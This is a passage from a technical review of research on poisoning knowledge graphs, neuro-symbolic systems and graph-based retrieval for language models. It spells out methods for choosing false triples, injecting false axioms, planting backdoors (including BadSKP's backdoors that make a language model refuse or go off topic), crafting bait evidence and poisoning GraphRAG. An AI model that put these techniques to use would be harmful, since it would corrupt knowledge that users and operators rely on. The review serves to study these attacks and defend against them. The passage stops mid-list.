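Song and Hoehndorf prove that soft axioms limit the damage. If corruption changes the total penalty on any combination by at most ε, that combination's log prior probability changes by at most 2βε, where β is the overall strength of the axioms. When they deleted soft axioms at random in tests on adding handwritten digits, recognition of individual digits worsened gradually.

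An attacker, however, would choose axioms deliberately. When the researchers injected a false axiom that favoured a particular shortcut, the system's reading of the digits shifted towards that shortcut, and shifted further as they increased the axiom's weight. The proven limit helps little here because ε grows with that weight. The researchers call this the main failure mode of their method.

It may also be hard to notice. When the researchers removed a correct axiom about the order of the two digits, the accuracy of the sums fell only from 0.988 to 0.986. But the network's score for recognising the digits, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.50 to 0.26. A maintainer who monitored only the final answers would probably have missed the change.

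### When a model neglects its graph

A program that reasons exactly will pass on errors in its inputs. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) demonstrates this by taking true concept labels, flipping each one with a fixed probability, and feeding them to a correct reasoning program. The program answered every question correctly when no labels were flipped, and its accuracy fell as more were flipped.

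Learning from many examples can hide such errors up to a point. In one experiment in *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025), a system had to infer which operation, such as addition or multiplication, connected the observed facts to the labels. As noise in the facts increased, performance changed little at first and then dropped sharply, between noise levels of 0.5 and 0.7 for addition and between 0.7 and 0.8 for multiplication. An attacker can choose errors that all bias the result in the same direction, so that they don't cancel out across many examples as random errors largely can.

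Models that combine a graph with a neural network may respond very differently. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) altered every triple in a graph and found that accuracy often hardly changed.

The researchers tested two kinds of model. One kind uses ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, to answer multiple-choice questions that require common sense. It converts the question and a candidate answer into one embedding and the related part of the graph into another, then scores the answer from both. The other kind recommends music or films using a graph of facts about them. The researchers trained each model on the original graph, froze its weights, altered the graph, and tested the model again.

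They altered the graphs in five ways:

- They swapped the relations of randomly chosen pairs of triples.
- They replaced each relation with the least plausible alternative.
- They redirected triples to different entities.
- They deleted all but ten triples.
- They trained a program to choose replacement relations that made the triples implausible but kept the model's performance high.

To measure how far a graph had changed, they used a separate link prediction model, trained on the original graph, to score the plausibility of each altered triple from 0 to 1, and then averaged the scores. The table below gives the results for the last kind of alteration. The first two rows show the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the other two show AUC, a ranking score for which random guessing gives 50.

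| Task and model | Original graph | Altered graph | No graph | Plausibility of triples, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | 57.21 | 55.52 | 53.41 | 0.94, 0.31 |
| OpenBookQA, MHGRN | 68.00 | 67.70 | 62.00 | 0.93, 0.25 |
| Last.FM music, RippleNet | 56.23 | 56.28 | 50.75 | 0.97, 0.31 |
| MovieLens films, RippleNet | 97.46 | 97.25 | 91.30 | 0.96, 0.27 |

The largest fall was 1.7 points, although most of the altered triples no longer made sense. For example, one triple changed from "handwritten is the opposite of print" to "print does not desire handwritten", and the model still chose the right answer.

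Raman and colleagues suggest that such models can be robust to noisy graphs. That fairly describes the scores, but it isn't evidence that the models are secure. A robust system uses its knowledge and still answers correctly when some of it is false. These models performed about as well when nearly every triple was wrong, so their performance can't have depended much on the triples' content. Correcting a false triple would presumably have had as little effect as corrupting a true one.

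Other results in the study support this reading. On OpenBookQA, one model scored 66.80 both with the full graph and with only ten triples left. When the researchers replaced the graph's embedding with zeros, that model still scored 64.80, compared with 62.00 for a model with no graph. More than half of the graph's apparent benefit therefore didn't depend on its contents at test time.

The altered graphs in the table are also the opposite of what an attacker would produce, because the program that chose the replacements was rewarded for keeping performance high. Its results show that a graph can be changed extensively without harm, but not whether a few changes could do harm. An attacker could change the answer to one chosen question without changing the average over a whole test set.

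Some of the less careful alterations did cause damage. On CommonsenseQA, all four simpler methods removed the benefit of having a graph. In the recommendation tests, changing relations made almost no difference, but deleting triples did. RippleNet's score on Last.FM fell to 45.98, which is worse than having no graph. These recommenders seem to have relied on which items were connected and very little on how, so an attacker could have done harm by removing connections but almost none by relabelling them.

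The study also casts doubt on using explanations to detect corruption. The question-answering models weight each path through the graph, and developers may present the highest-weighted path as the reason for an answer. Three people rated the readability of such paths for 30 questions per test. On CommonsenseQA, paths from the altered graph scored 0.35 out of 1, and paths from the original scored 0.36. On OpenBookQA, the altered graph's paths scored 0.20 and the original's scored 0.36. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, so these scores are rough, but even the original paths made little sense to them.

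The question-answering models were built on BERT, a 2018 text encoder that is tiny by current standards. The findings may not apply to a large language model that reads triples as text, and they don't apply to a logic program, which can't skip a fact that its rules require. In systems that answer multi-step questions from embeddings, like those that Xi and colleagues attacked, the effect of a false triple also depends on the structure of the query.

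### When a fixed program blocks an attack

Rules can also stop corruption that comes from the neural network. Corallo and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by planting backdoors in DeepProbLog systems. Their attacker could alter 10% of the training images and their labels but not the logic program.

The researchers added a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint warping, to the chosen images and gave them false labels. They compared each DeepProbLog system with an ordinary network that had the same image encoder but a learned output layer instead of the program. The attack success rate was the share of inputs that the system answered correctly without the trigger but as the attacker wanted with it.

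In two of the tasks, the system takes an image of one handwritten digit, receives a second digit as a trusted number, and adds or multiplies the two. The attacker controls only the image. If the attacker wants the product to be 13, the program can't produce it however the network classifies the image, because no two digits from 0 to 9 multiply to 13. The attack's success rate was 0 for every kind of trigger, although two of them reached about 0.89 against the ordinary network.

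If the attacker wants the product to be 0, the trigger only has to make the network read one factor as 0, since zero times anything is zero. In this case, the success rate with the patch was 0.999, the same as for the ordinary network.

Corallo and colleagues measure this difference with what they call reachability. For each concept that a trigger could make the network report, they calculate the share of test inputs for which the program would turn that concept into the attacker's answer. The highest share is the target's reachability. For addition with a target of 13, a trigger that makes the network report a 6 works only when the trusted number is 7, or about one time in ten. If a trigger always produces the same concept, its success rate can't exceed the target's reachability.

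| Task | Attacker's target | Reachability | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 13 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Matching clothes | bag | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Matching clothes | T-shirt | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Driving | go forward | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Driving | go forward and stop | 0 | 0 |

The averages cover four kinds of trigger. One failed on the arithmetic tasks even against the ordinary network, while the other three had success rates above 0.9 when the target was a product of 0.

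In the driving task, the program blocked only the contradictory command to go forward and stop at the same time. It allowed "no action", which never occurs in the original data, and the patch produced that command in 99% of cases. The program gave almost no protection against an attacker who wanted a legitimate command such as "stop", because stopping a car on a motorway breaks none of its rules.

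The program also gave little protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. In these untargeted attacks, the researchers trained the systems to shift each answer to a neighbouring one. With the patch as the trigger, the success rate on addition was 0.93 for DeepProbLog and 0.98 for the ordinary network. With the warping, the attack succeeded more often on DeepProbLog (0.86) than on the ordinary network (0.56). DeepProbLog's network had learned to misread each digit as the next one up, and the program then added the wrong digits correctly. On multiplication, however, the warping succeeded in less than 1% of cases, because the shifted answer is seldom a product that the program can output.

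In the network's internal representations, images with the trigger already formed a separate group when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, a lower rate than in the ordinary network. So the network still learned the backdoor, and the program kept it from reaching the output only when the target was impossible. If the manufacturer reused such a network with different rules, the backdoor might start to work.

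Three bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology add minor evidence from tests of systems in which rules guide training but don't control the output. Two of them used semantic loss, which adds a penalty during training when the network's outputs break a rule.

Becerra Merodio (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, trained networks to label faces and planted a backdoor that made them report a moustache. The attack succeeded 98.8% of the time against an ordinary network and 68.1% of the time against one trained with 50 rules, some of which involved moustaches. Without the moustache rules, the success rate was 99.5%. A much heavier penalty for breaking the rules cut the success rate to 9.4%, but balanced accuracy on clean images fell from about 78% to 63%.

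Hamar (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, tested rules about animals against a backdoor attack. Rules that a program had extracted from the data did little to stop the attack, but a smaller set that Hamar had partly checked by hand substantially reduced its success.

The third thesis concerns Logic Tensor Networks, which turn logical formulas into a training objective. In Chiru's *How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (2025), attacks on an arithmetic task succeeded about 15% of the time when the poisoned images kept their true labels, and about 75% of the time with false labels. These are small student projects, and Becerra Merodio used only one random seed. Still, the semantic loss results agree with those of Corallo and colleagues that rules help only if they bear on the answer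 the attacker wants.

### Guarantees that assume correct rules

The protection that Corallo and colleagues measured depends on the attacker being unable to change the program. The program's rules and facts determine reachability, so an attacker who corrupts them can raise it.

In the clothing task, this might take only one false fact. The program never accepts a T-shirt with ankle boots. They are worn on different parts of the body, so they must fail the requirement that both items suit the same season. The program also has a category for items that suit every season, and a false fact that put T-shirts in it would make the combination acceptable. On the researchers' test inputs, this would raise the highest possible success rate for a T-shirt backdoor from about 0.60 to at least 0.68. The attacker wouldn't need to change the network or the trigger.

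Other evidence that reasoning makes systems safer rests on similar assumptions. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) reports attacks that made small changes to images of digits so that systems would add the digits incorrectly. With five images, the attacks succeeded in 99% of cases against an ordinary network but in only 10% to 11% against neural-symbolic systems. The rule for addition was correct throughout, and a false rule could produce a wrong sum even from unaltered images.

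Formal verification, which proves that a system always has some property, has the same weakness. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* points out that a proof about a system's concepts changes its meaning if the network has learned those concepts wrongly. A false rule can also change what a proof means. Suppose the manufacturer has proved that its software never places an order with an unapproved supplier. If an attacker then injects the rule that every registered supplier is approved, the proof is still valid, but the software can order from companies that nobody has audited.

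## How do false facts mislead models trained on a graph?

A false fact affects a link prediction model only through training, when it shifts some entities' embeddings away from where the true facts put them. The model has no approval rule that an attacker can satisfy with a single triple, so the attacker has to predict which of millions of possible triples will move the right embedding in the right direction. As *RAG Safety* (2025) notes, most research on poisoned knowledge graphs deals with such models, and most of the attacks target specific facts. One exception, *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), uses learned rules to degrade a graph as a whole.

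### The first attacks

Two groups published attacks in April and May 2019, and each called its own the first. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tried to make models rank chosen true facts lower. They aimed to shift the embeddings of entities, because a relation usually appears in too many facts for a few changes to shift its embedding. For example, Freebase, a large public graph, had over 30 million entities but only 1,345 types of relation.

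Suppose a rival wants a TransE model to stop predicting (S, audited_by, F). As in the earlier example, S is at (1, 2), audited_by is the step (2, 0), and F is at (3, 2). The rival works out which way to move S to lower the triple's score, for example upwards to (1, 3). A useful triple to add is one that would fit better if S were at the new position. The false triple (S, audited_by, G), with G at (3, 5), scores −3 now and would score −2 after the move, so training on it will pull S upwards. A useful triple to delete is a true one that fits S's current position but would fit badly at the new one, because it helps hold S in place. The rival scores all the candidates and makes as many of the best changes as the budget allows.

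Anyone who checks the facts about S might notice these changes, so Zhang and colleagues also tried an indirect attack. It changes facts about S's neighbours and relies on training to spread the shift to S.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 facts from each of two graphs. On WN18, which comes from the dictionary database WordNet, deleting a single fact per target cut TransE's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on the targets from 0.39 to 0.11. For RESCAL, an older model, it fell from 0.41 to 0.02. On FB15K, which comes from Freebase, four deletions per target cut TransE's MRR only from 0.26 to 0.19. The researchers attribute the difference to density, since an entity in FB15K has many more facts that constrain its embedding.

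Adding facts did less harm. Six additions per target on WN18 cut TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.21, but eight on FB15K cut it only from 0.26 to 0.24, the same as random additions. The evidence for the indirect attack is even weaker. With five deletions per target on WN18, it lowered TransE's MRR by 0.04, while random indirect deletions raised it by 0.05. With only 100 targets, changes of that size could easily be due to chance.

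The other group, Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, allowed the attacker one false fact per target, and it had to have the same object as the target. Even so, a target in YAGO3-10, a graph of about 123,000 entities, can have 4.5 million candidates, and retraining the model for each one is impractical. They estimated the effect instead. If every embedding were a single number, adding the false fact would shift the object's embedding by about

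(1 − φ)z / (H + φ(1 − φ)z²)

Here z combines the false fact's subject and relation, φ is the probability the model already assigns to the false fact, and H measures how strongly the existing data constrain the object. A false fact has almost no effect if the model already treats it as near certain or if it concerns an entity with a very large H. To avoid trying every candidate, the researchers calculated the most harmful value of z and trained a second network to convert it back into an actual subject and relation.

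One of the models they attacked was DistMult, which multiplies the embeddings of subject, relation and object number by number and adds up the products. On YAGO3-10, their best attack reduced the share of test facts that DistMult ranked first from 37% to 27%. The paper's summary reports a fall of 50.7 percentage points, but that figure comes from 100 facts that the model had narrowly ranked first. Adding random false facts moved about 12 of those 100 out of first place.

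Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found that an attacker usually does more damage by promoting a false answer than by demoting the true one. On WN18, attacks on the true fact reduced DistMult's Hits@1 from 0.93 to 0.86, while attacks that raised the false runner-up's score reduced it to 0.79. They explain that a false fact's score is easier to change because it has no existing evidence, while a true fact is supported by other facts.

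Deletion attacks can also help explain a prediction, because they identify the fact whose removal would change it most. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) includes the 2019 poisoning method among its explanation techniques.

### Promoting a decoy

The attack in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) works by promoting false answers. To demote (S, audited_by, F), the attacker chooses a decoy such as (S, audited_by, G) and tries to make the model rank G above F.

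The obvious method would be to add the decoy to the graph. But the filtered setting would then remove the decoy from the list of candidates, so it would no longer compete with F. The attacker instead adds facts from which the model will infer the decoy. Models that train on a graph pick up regularities that work much like Horn rules, and the attack exploits three of them:

| Pattern | Rule | False facts that support the decoy |
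|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | (x, r, y) → (y, r, x) | (G, audited_by, S) |
| Inversion | (x, r′, y) → (y, r, x) | (G, audits, S) |
| Composition | (x, r₁, z) and (z, r₂, y) → (x, r, y) | (S, certified_under, H) and (H, run_by, G) |

In the last row, H is a certification scheme that G supposedly runs. In each case, the decoy is the head of the rule, and the attacker adds the facts in the rule's body.

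The attacker already knows the relation for symmetry, and finds relations for the other patterns by arithmetic on the model's embeddings. In TransE, following a relation and then its inverse should lead back to the start, so the two steps should add up to zero. Since audited_by is (2, 0), the attacker looks for the relation closest to (−2, 0). For composition, the attacker looks for two steps that add up to (2, 0), such as (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). DistMult multiplies instead of adding, so the embeddings of two inverse relations should multiply to about 1 in every position, and those of a composed pair should multiply to the embedding of the target's relation.

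The attacker must also choose G from all the entities in the graph. One method uses what Bhardwaj and colleagues call a soft truth score, which measures how far the model's current scores obey a rule. It first converts the score of each triple into a value between 0 and 1. For symmetry, let a be the value of the false fact (G, audited_by, S) and b the value of the decoy (S, audited_by, G). The rule "if a, then b" is equivalent to "not a, or b". The method takes "not a" as 1 − a, and "p or q" as p + q − pq, which gives

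(1 − a) + b − (1 − a)b = ab − a + 1

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the soft truth score is 0.09 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.19. It is low because the model rates the false fact as plausible but gives a low score to the conclusion that the pattern suggests. G is therefore a good decoy, since adding the false fact should raise the decoy's score. If b were already 0.9, the soft truth score would be 0.91, and the decoy's score could rise only a little. The attacker chooses the candidate with the lowest soft truth score.

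This method can't work as intended on DistMult. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so DistMult always gives (G, audited_by, S) and (S, audited_by, G) the same score. This makes a equal to b, so the soft truth score can never fall below 0.75. The method then only chooses the entity whose value is closest to 0.5.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of choosing the decoy. The first was to pick the candidate that the model ranks just below the true answer, since it should need only a small increase in score to outrank it. The second was to pick the entity whose embedding differs most in direction from F's. For DistMult, the second method gave the best results on both graphs they tested.

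### Why symmetry worked best

The researchers tested TransE, DistMult, ComplEx (a version of DistMult with complex numbers) and ConvE (a small neural network). The graphs were WN18RR and FB15k-237, which are versions of WN18 and FB15K without the inverse relations that had made some answers too easy to guess. The targets were the test facts that each model ranked in its top ten, which numbered between 1,195 and 5,359. They added the false facts for all the targets at once, retrained the model with the same settings, and measured the targets' ranks again.

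The attacker had full knowledge of the model but could only add facts. Each target got two decoys, one for its subject and one for its object. The symmetry and inversion attacks therefore added at most two false facts per target, and the composition attack added at most four. The symmetry attack on DistMult could add about 2,600 facts to the 86,835 in WN18RR's training set, or 3%.

The table below gives MRR on the targets, using whichever way of choosing decoys did the most damage:

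| Graph and model | Before | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
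| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Symmetry did the most damage in every row. On WN18RR, it cut ComplEx's Hits@1 from 0.84 to 0.24.

DistMult can't distinguish a triple from its reverse, so adding (G, audited_by, S) raises the decoy's score exactly as much as adding the decoy itself would. The evaluation filters out only the triple that the attacker added, so the decoy stays on the list of candidates. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a similar explanation for the results with ComplEx and ConvE, which tend to give a triple and its reverse similar scores.

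TransE distinguishes directions. With G at (3, 5), the false fact (G, audited_by, S) fits best if S moves to (5, 5), whereas the decoy fits best if S moves to (1, 5). The false fact probably does damage by moving S away from the position where it fits F, whether or not the decoy then fits better.

Inversion had few patterns to exploit because neither graph contained inverse relations. When the researchers repeated the test on WN18, which does contain them, inversion became the best attack on ComplEx and cut its MRR from 0.99 to 0.84.

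An attacker who picked the wrong method for a model could make it better at predicting the facts the attack was meant to hide. On WN18RR, the composition attack raised TransE's MRR on those facts from 0.36 to 0.53. The dataset has no relations that compose in this way, and Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that adding the pattern helped TransE with triples in general, since the decoys' ranks improved too. The symmetry attack also raised TransE's MRR, to 0.57, when it used the soft truth score to choose decoys.

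The smaller falls on FB15k-237 again fit the explanation that dense graphs are harder to poison. It has about 19 training facts per entity, compared with about 2 in WN18RR. Much of the fall may also have had little to do with the choice of false facts. False facts chosen by symmetry cut ComplEx's MRR from 0.61 to 0.51, but random facts from across the whole graph cut it to 0.55. The researchers had picked targets that the first model ranked highly, and some of these would probably have ranked lower after any retraining.

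### Attacking questions with several steps

Xi and colleagues attacked systems that answer longer questions, such as the earlier one about malware that targets BusyBox. Their attack, ROAR, is mainly meant to create a backdoor. It has four steps.

First, the attacker builds a surrogate system by sampling questions and answers from the partial copy of the graph and training embeddings and reasoning functions on them. The attacker can then test changes without touching the real system.

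Second, the attacker ignores individual facts and asks where the embeddings should be. For a trigger about malware that targets BusyBox, the attacker adjusts the embeddings of BusyBox and its neighbours and keeps all the others fixed. The aim is to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = (average distance from questions with the trigger to the attacker's answer) + λ × (average distance from other questions to their correct answers)

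The first part makes the attack effective, the second keeps it hidden, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the first part with a term that pushes the questions away from their correct answers.

Third, the attacker looks for false facts that would move the embeddings to roughly those positions. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the best position for BusyBox is (4, 1) and the relation targeted_by adds (1, 2), which gives (5, 3). A malware entity at (5, 2) is one unit from that point and one at (2, 3) is three units away, so the first makes a better false fact. ROAR scores every candidate by this distance and keeps the closest ones, up to the budget.

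It considers only plausible candidates, which are those whose relation already links an entity of the subject's category to an entity of the object's category. A false claim that Brickerbot launches distributed denial-of-service attacks passes, because the graph already links other attacks of this type to malware. Many of the facts that a symmetry attack adds would fail this check. For example, (G, audited_by, S) would fail if the graph had no other case of a supplier auditing an auditing firm.

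In the fourth step, the attacker releases the false facts into the sources that feed the real graph, and they take effect when the operator retrains the system.

### Adding bait to the question

ROAR can also use query misguiding, in which the attacker plants extra behaviour that has to outweigh the real evidence in the analyst's question. Xi and colleagues call this behaviour "bait evidence".

The method again starts with embeddings. The system finds an answer by intersecting the regions that match each piece of evidence, so the attacker calculates where an extra region must be to move the intersection to the desired answer. The attacker then searches the surrogate graph backwards from that answer. In the researchers' example, the desired answer is to reset credentials, which is a remedy for malware called Miori. Miori is known to run code remotely on its victims, so the malware author makes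 the new program do that too. The analyst then asks about malware that targets BusyBox, permanently disables devices and runs code remotely, and the last detail moves the answer towards resetting credentials.

An attacker can combine the two methods by alternating between them. In each round, the attacker chooses false facts, updates the surrogate system, and then chooses bait that works with those facts.

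### What ROAR achieved

Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on a security graph with 996,000 facts, a medical graph with 5.6 million, and two general graphs, which were versions of Freebase and WordNet. By default, the attacker could add up to 100 false facts and two pieces of bait. For each backdoor, they chose an answer that the clean system ranked low. The table gives Hits@5 for the attacker's answer on questions containing the trigger:

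| Question about | Before | False facts only | Bait only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Its mitigation | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Medical treatment | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Freebase | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| WordNet | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

In the medical treatment test, the trigger was a sore throat and the attacker's answer was a plausible one, throat lozenges. The Freebase test shows that ROAR can also promote an irrelevant answer. Its trigger involved the degree of Doctor of Medicine, and the attacker's answer was *The Communist Manifesto*.

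A place in the top five also matters less if the user reads only the first answer. For treatment, the attacker's answer had an MRR of 0.59 with false facts alone and 0.71 with bait added. Combined with the Hits@5 figures, these values imply that the lozenges came first for 27% to 52% of the questions with false facts alone, and for 44% to 65% with bait added.

For comparison, the attacks by Zhang and colleagues and by Bhardwaj and colleagues were adapted to the same task and budget. The better of the two reached a Hits@5 of 0.36 for treatment and 0.12 for vulnerabilities. These attacks moved the trigger's entities towards the desired answer but did not optimise for the questions in which the trigger would appear, whereas ROAR optimises over a sample of them.

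Bait did better than false facts in every test. The attacker can tailor bait to each question but has to use the same false facts for every question with the trigger. The comparison favours bait, though, because it assumes that the attacker can predict what the analyst will ask and that the analyst will record every piece of planted evidence.

The targeted attacks had a different pattern. With false facts alone, Hits@5 for the correct answer fell from 0.98 to 0.72 for vulnerabilities and from 0.78 to 0.68 for treatments. With bait added, it fell to 0.06 and 0.45, respectively. So treatment questions were the easiest for promoting a chosen answer, but among the hardest for suppressing the correct ones. Xi and colleagues attribute such differences to the graphs' structure. In the medical graph, each treatment links to 16 diagnoses on average, while most mitigations in the security graph belong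 to a single vulnerability.

On questions without the trigger, both kinds of ROAR attack lowered MRR and Hits@5 by at most 0.05, so an operator who checked only the system's overall accuracy would probably not have noticed them.

### What makes the attack easier or harder

A hundred false facts make up about 0.01% of the security graph and less than 0.002% of the medical one. Combined with one or two pieces of bait, 50 to 100 false facts were nearly always enough to get close to the best result. Adding more didn't always help, and backdoor attacks with 200 false facts did worse. ROAR picks each fact without considering how it interacts with the others, so the extra ones can work against each other. In their conference slides, Xi and colleagues also note that the gains shrink as the number of false facts grows.

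An attacker doesn't need to know the whole graph. For the medical and general graphs, the attack worked almost as well when the surrogate contained half of the real facts as when it contained all of them. For the security graph, the surrogate needed about 70% of the facts to work that well. The attack became sharply less effective once the overlap fell below about 30% for the medical and general graphs and 50% for the security graph. The surrogates were missing facts at random, so a real attacker may need more overlap than these thresholds suggest.

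Knowing less about the model weakens the attack more. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021), suggested that an attack prepared on one model should transfer to another because common embedding models behave alike. Xi and colleagues tested this by giving the surrogate a different type of embedding from the real system. False facts alone then raised the attacker's Hits@5 by 0.50 instead of 0.76 on treatment questions, and by only 0.14 instead of 0.50 on vulnerability questions. The researchers conclude that ROAR remains effective, which is fair for treatment questions and for attacks with bait, but false facts alone lost most of their effect on vulnerability questions.

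ROAR was less successful on questions with more separate paths from known entities to the answer, because each path adds a condition that the answer must meet. If an analyst specifies the product, the type of attack and the technique, the question has three such paths, and the model has to weigh a false fact about the product against two pieces of sound evidence.

Longer paths had the opposite effect. The system applies a learned function at every step, which adds a small error, so a long path constrains the answer only loosely. If the trigger is a short path and the rest of the question consists of long ones, the trigger has the most influence on the answer. But a long trigger is worse for the attacker, because the false facts are close to its starting point and their influence fades with each step towards the answer.

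The attack also worked when the graph was incomplete. The researchers removed a quarter of the vulnerabilities or diagnoses, then asked about mitigations and treatments that depended on the missing entries. For treatment questions, false facts raised the attacker's Hits@5 from 0.08 to 0.69, and to 0.85 with bait. Such questions are realistic because analysts facing a new threat often ask about malware that the graph does not yet contain.

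The experiments make the attack look easier than it would be in one respect, because Xi and colleagues inserted the false triples and the bait directly. A real attacker would have to write reports from which the extraction software produced exactly those triples, and build malware that really showed the extra behaviour. The researchers acknowledge this gap. They also tested two defences, filtering out ill-fitting facts and training on misleading questions, and found neither sufficient.

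### Newer attacks on embeddings

Recent work has reduced what the attacker needs to know. In *LLMAtKGE*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose one fact to delete or add for each target, without access to the model under attack. Their software first shortlists candidates, using similarity of meaning for deletions and position in the graph for additions. The language model then picks one from a multiple-choice question and gives its reasons.

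The targets were facts that all four of the models under attack had ranked first, so their MRR started at 1. The table compares the language model's choices with random ones for three of those models:

| Change and model | WN18RR, random | WN18RR, chosen | FB15k-237, random | FB15k-237, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, DistMult | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Delete, ConvE | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
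| Delete, TransE | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Add, DistMult | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Add, ConvE | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Add, TransE | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Deletion badly damaged models trained on WN18RR, except TransE. An example in the paper suggests why. The target fact was that "feverish" is a word form related to "pyrexia", and the language model selected the reverse fact for deletion, that "pyrexia" is related to "feverish". WN18RR contains many such pairs, and models that score a triple and its reverse alike depend heavily on them. Bhardwaj and colleagues exploited the same weakness by adding reversed facts.

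These pairs can also be found without a language model. AnyBURL, a program that learns rules from a graph, selected deletions that cut DistMult's MRR on WN18RR to 0.29 and ConvE's to 0.22. On FB15k-237, an earlier attack that used a smaller language model was more effective against DistMult (0.57) than the new attack.

Additions remained a weak attack. Against DistMult on FB15k-237, the chosen additions did no more damage than random ones. The language model can give a fluent reason why each addition might work, but that reason is not evidence that it did.

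False facts can also enter during federated training, in which several organisations train embeddings together. Li and colleagues describe work by Zhou and colleagues on this setting, where the poisoning can come from a participant or from the coordinating server.

Some systems also feed graph embeddings to a language model. An encoder turns the relevant part of the graph into a "soft prompt", a list of numbers that the language model receives alongside the user's text. *BadSKP* (2026) studies backdoors that use this route to make the language model refuse to answer or produce irrelevant output. In one setting, the encoder is clean and the attacker can only give some entities in the graph false but plausible descriptions. The attacker must know the encoder and the language model, because the method optimises the false descriptions against them. The paper's stated aim is to find out whether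 such an attacker could exploit this route at all, and it does not assume that attackers would have this knowledge of every deployed system.

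## How do attacks on language models that retrieve from a graph work?

An attack on a language model that retrieves from a graph can take effect without anyone retraining the model. But if software builds the graph from documents, a false sentence has to survive several steps before the model reads it.

### Where a false sentence can get lost

Suppose the manufacturer runs GraphRAG over audit reports and public notices. F has audited S, and a genuine notice reports that F has lost its accreditation. An employee asks whether the firm that audited S is accredited. S wants the answer to be yes, so it publishes a web page that repeats this question and then states that S's auditor is accredited.

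PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on plain text retrieval, uses a page that repeats a question and gives a false answer. The repeated question makes the page similar to what an employee asks, so the software fetches it and the language model reads the false answer. In GraphRAG, the same page can fail at every step.

During extraction, the repeated question adds little or nothing to the graph because it states no complete fact, as Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *KEPo*. The extracting language model may also omit the false statement. If the genuine notice is in the same chunk of text, the model may write a description that agrees with the notice rather than the false statement.

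The software then merges mentions that have the same name. The page refers to "S's auditor" and never names F, so the graph may gain a separate node called "S's auditor" with a single link, while F's node keeps the true information. A node with so few links tends to form a tiny community or become a minor detail in a larger one, and the community's summary may leave it out.

GraphRAG has two search modes. Global search answers from the community summaries. Local search picks the entities most similar to the question and collects the relationships around them. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that local search first favours relationships between two of the chosen entities, then those whose entities have many links. If F has 40 links and "S's auditor" has one, the false statement may rank too low to fit in the prompt. Even if it fits, the language model may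 read both statements and base its answer on the genuine notice.

The false page may also reach the language model without going through the graph, even if extraction missed the false statement, because GraphRAG and LightRAG, a lighter system of the same kind, add some of the original text chunks to the prompt. Conversely, a document's wording can reach the prompt through the graph when its text chunks are blocked. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports that this happened in 14 of the 16 cases that could show it, after the chunks of a document missing from the list of approved sources were blocked. The wording came from the graph's descriptions of entities and relationships.

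Liang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on four sets of about 300 questions. It succeeded on 97% of cybersecurity questions with plain text retrieval and on 68% with GraphRAG. On medical questions, the rate fell from 70% to 59%. The graph therefore gave some protection, but the attack still succeeded on most questions. These figures cover only the final answers, so they don't show how many false statements were lost at each step.

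### Replacing a relation that many questions share

Liang and colleagues designed GragPoison, an attack on GraphRAG that targets an intermediate fact instead of the answer. For example, the questions "Is the firm that audited S accredited?" and "Where is the firm that audited S based?" both depend on the triple (S, audited_by, F). If the attacker gets the system to use (S, audited_by, G) instead, both answers will describe the wrong firm.

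The attacker can add documents and knows the target questions, but can't see the graph or the existing documents. The attack has three steps:

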